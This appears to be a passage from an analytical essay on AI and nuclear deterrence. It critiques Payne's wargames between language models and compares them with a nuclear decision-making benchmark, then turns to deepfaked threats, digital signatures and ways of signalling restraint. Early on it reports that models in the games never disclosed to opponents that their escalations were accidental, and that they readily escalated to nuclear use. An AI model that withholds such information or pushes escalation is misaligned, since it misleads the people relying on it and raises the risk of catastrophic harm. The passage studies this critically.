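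Payne also counted 285 conditional threats that players made about later turns. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. He takes this as evidence that threats usually failed, but he doesn't report how often players de-escalated without being threatened, so the threats may have helped a little, made no difference or backfired.

The models' handling of accidents is more worrying. In 18 of the 21 games, accidents escalated a player's action beyond what it had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident. The instructions prompted players to consider telling the opponent, but none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and judged the other player's character by them.

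Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the sides rated each other just as credible, but the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once, so the different outcomes could come from differences between the models.

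### What the 95 per cent refers to

Payne uses the study's most widely quoted figure, 95 per cent (20 of 21 games), for two different results. In 20 games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting weapons on alert; in the other game, only one side did. In 20 games, at least one side reached the part of the scale that he labels tactical nuclear use. Threats of strategic strikes, which would hit cities, occurred in 76 per cent of games. Strategic nuclear war happened three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it.

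News reports often confused nuclear signalling with nuclear use. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave the same figure for tactical nuclear use further down. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opened by saying that the models had "launched nuclear strikes" in 95 per cent of scenarios, then used the figure for signalling. In his own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in almost all the games.

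The figure for tactical nuclear use may still be too high. Payne counted every action numbered 450 or more as tactical use, but two of those actions, 850 and 950, are threats against cities. A player could have made such a threat without firing anything, and Payne mentions three cases in which strategic threats came before any nuclear use. Counting players instead of games also gives a lower figure. The percentages for the three models imply that 32 of the 42 players (two per game), or 76 per cent, reached 450.

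### A benchmark with a very different result

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) found far less nuclear use. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The team gave each model each prompt five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

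Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't fully explain why the results are so different.

Part of the gap comes from giving models many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one player would go nuclear in about 48 per cent of games. Reaching 95 per cent would require a chance of about 9 per cent per decision.

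The rules of Payne's games probably explain much of the rest. The player who escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead ended the game. Some scenarios also pushed players towards nuclear weapons. In one, players were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Payne finds it remarkable that no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, but under these rules a player who conceded would usually have lost territory.

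Jensen and colleagues also found that the same model often gives different advice when asked again. When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. A government that consulted a model once could therefore mistake a chance result for a considered judgement. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement, though answers that agree can still be wrong.

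The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, models on average chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, since some countries threaten early nuclear use. Language can matter too. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

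Unlike those two studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people facing the same choices, in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models of the time could be more aggressive than national security experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' answers. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models did.

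### Do such games resemble real decisions?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide data about language models, not people. Wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, including how players argue within a team and which intelligence they ignore. A model has no career, country or family to lose. Panda and Reddie are also unsurprised that models escalate, because the published writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons while keeping their doubts private.

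This is a convincing objection to using Payne's games to predict how presidents would behave. It matters less if the concern is what a president's advisers might read. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders would never follow a machine's advice on nuclear weapons against their own judgement. That is probably true, but, as Shanahan warned, AI can shape the reports they base that judgement on. Software trained mainly on public threats might also overestimate how willing an opponent is to fight.

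The exact percentages will not hold for long, because newer models have already superseded all three that Payne tested. Payne expected this and recommends testing whether the patterns persist across model generations. The study's design problems will last longer. A better study would let players see a threat before they have to respond, vary how much the sender gives up or risks by making it, and give human experts the same scenarios.

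### Showing software without giving it away

A state can also try to deter by showing what its AI can do, but this is harder than showing ships or missiles. AI Frontiers points out that rivals can count tanks and understand the physics of a warhead. They can estimate the size of a data centre, but not how well its software would perform in battle. As in the CSIS games, a government may have to decide how to respond without knowing how good its opponent's AI is.

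Suppose new guidance software raises a state's chance of winning a war from 50 to 70 per cent, and its opponent will attack if it thinks its own chance is at least 40 per cent. If the state keeps the software secret, the opponent puts its chance at 50 per cent, so it attacks and probably loses. If the state reveals the software, the opponent puts its chance at 30 per cent and holds back. But the opponent might learn enough from this to develop a countermeasure within six months. If the countermeasure raises its chance to 45 per cent, it is willing to attack again, and revealing the software has deterred it for only six months.

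Revealing a capability therefore makes sense when an attack seems close or when a countermeasure would take years. A large drone fleet is better to reveal than a flaw in the opponent's software, because the fleet still poses a threat once the opponent knows about it, while the opponent may be able to fix the flaw within days. A state can also show results without revealing its methods, for example by letting foreign observers watch its drones hit targets under heavy jamming.

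Observers might doubt such a demonstration, though, because it is easy to fake. Humans could be flying the drones over a protected radio link, or the software might work only on that test range. States also have reasons to exaggerate what their AI can do, and rivals have reasons to believe the worst. AI Frontiers cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead. A rival that overestimates a state's AI may be deterred, but it may also rush to build more weapons.

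Secrecy also makes it more likely that both sides will overestimate their chances of winning a war, since each knows about its own software but not the other's.

### Forged threats

Generative AI makes it easy to imitate a leader's face and voice. In March 2022, hackers posted a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site, in which he appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly released a real video denying it. AI Frontiers reports that deepfakes have since misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

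A forger can imitate a signal, for example with a video in which a president threatens an attack or promises not to defend an ally. A forger can also hide a real signal among fakes. If a president records one genuine warning and forgers release nine convincing fakes with different messages, an opponent who can't tell them apart has a one in ten chance of picking the real one.

Forgery can also weaken the audience costs that make a public promise believable. If voters are used to fakes, a leader who promised to defend an ally can later claim that the recording of the promise is fake. The opponent knows this, so it has less reason to believe the promise. A promise made in a speech to a full parliament is much harder to disown than one made in a video clip, because so many people witnessed it.

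Governments can authenticate messages with digital signatures. The sender uses a secret key to produce a code that fits only that message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a single word, the check fails. Signatures are very useful between governments, provided the two sides exchanged public keys before the crisis and nobody has stolen the secret ones. They are less useful for persuading the public, because most voters won't check them, and an unsigned video is suspicious only if the leader always signs real ones.

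A digital signature proves who sent a threat and that nobody has altered it, but the sender could still be bluffing. Authentication therefore protects costly signals from forgery, but senders still need those signals to show resolve.

Physical signals are harder to forge, because a fake division has to show up in satellite images, radio intercepts and spies' reports at the same time. As videos become less trustworthy, moving real troops may become more convincing by comparison. But a forger who gets into the computers that combine these reports could add or remove a division from the combined picture without touching the sensors. Keeping some sources separate and letting analysts see the original images would make this attack harder.

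### Promising restraint with AI

States may also need to convince others that they would not use AI to attack or dominate them. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied Quek's four kinds of cost (sunk, tied-hands, instalment and reducible) to AI signals from both governments and companies. In one of their examples, the AI company Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product, giving up the chance to be first. But outsiders who didn't know about the delay could learn nothing from it, and those who did might have wondered whether Claude was just not ready.

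In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the much harder problem of how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will gain overwhelming power from AI and use that power to threaten their survival. Such rivals might start a preventive war even if AI could never make a country this powerful.

Sunk costs can reveal resolve, but they can't show restraint here. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a preventive war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 20 on a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 70, because it would avoid the war and could dominate its rivals later. The aggressive government can therefore match whatever the restrained one spends. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

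Tying hands could work if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 50. Both types of government would then make the promise, so rivals would not learn which type they faced, but neither type would gain by breaking it. A penalty that large would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that already dominated them. Intentions can also change when an aggressive president succeeds a restrained one.

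Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, which the United States would incur up front and recover by keeping its word. For example, it could place a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But the loss would again have to outweigh the gain from domination, and the United States might try to capture the chips at the start of its attack.

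Another approach is to build the limits into the machines. "Active shields" are weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. A related system would automatically disable American weapons or data centres if it detected an American first strike. Rivals would need proof that nobody could trick or remove these controls, and that the United States had no secret weapons without them. A simpler limit, such as a missile that switches itself off when it enters another country's airspace, would be easier to check because the missile would only need to track its own location.

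The United States could adopt weaker measures sooner, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The requirement would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an attack by AI-enabled weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire, because rivals might take them as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready.

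Weak restraint measures may still be enough to prevent an attack if rivals are unsure about the danger. Suppose a rival would start a preventive war if it saw more than a 40 per cent chance of American domination. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI can make domination possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then choose to dominate. Multiplying these gives about 45 per cent, so the rival attacks. If restraint measures reduced only the last figure, from 80 to 60 per cent, the total would fall to about 34 per cent and the rival would wait.
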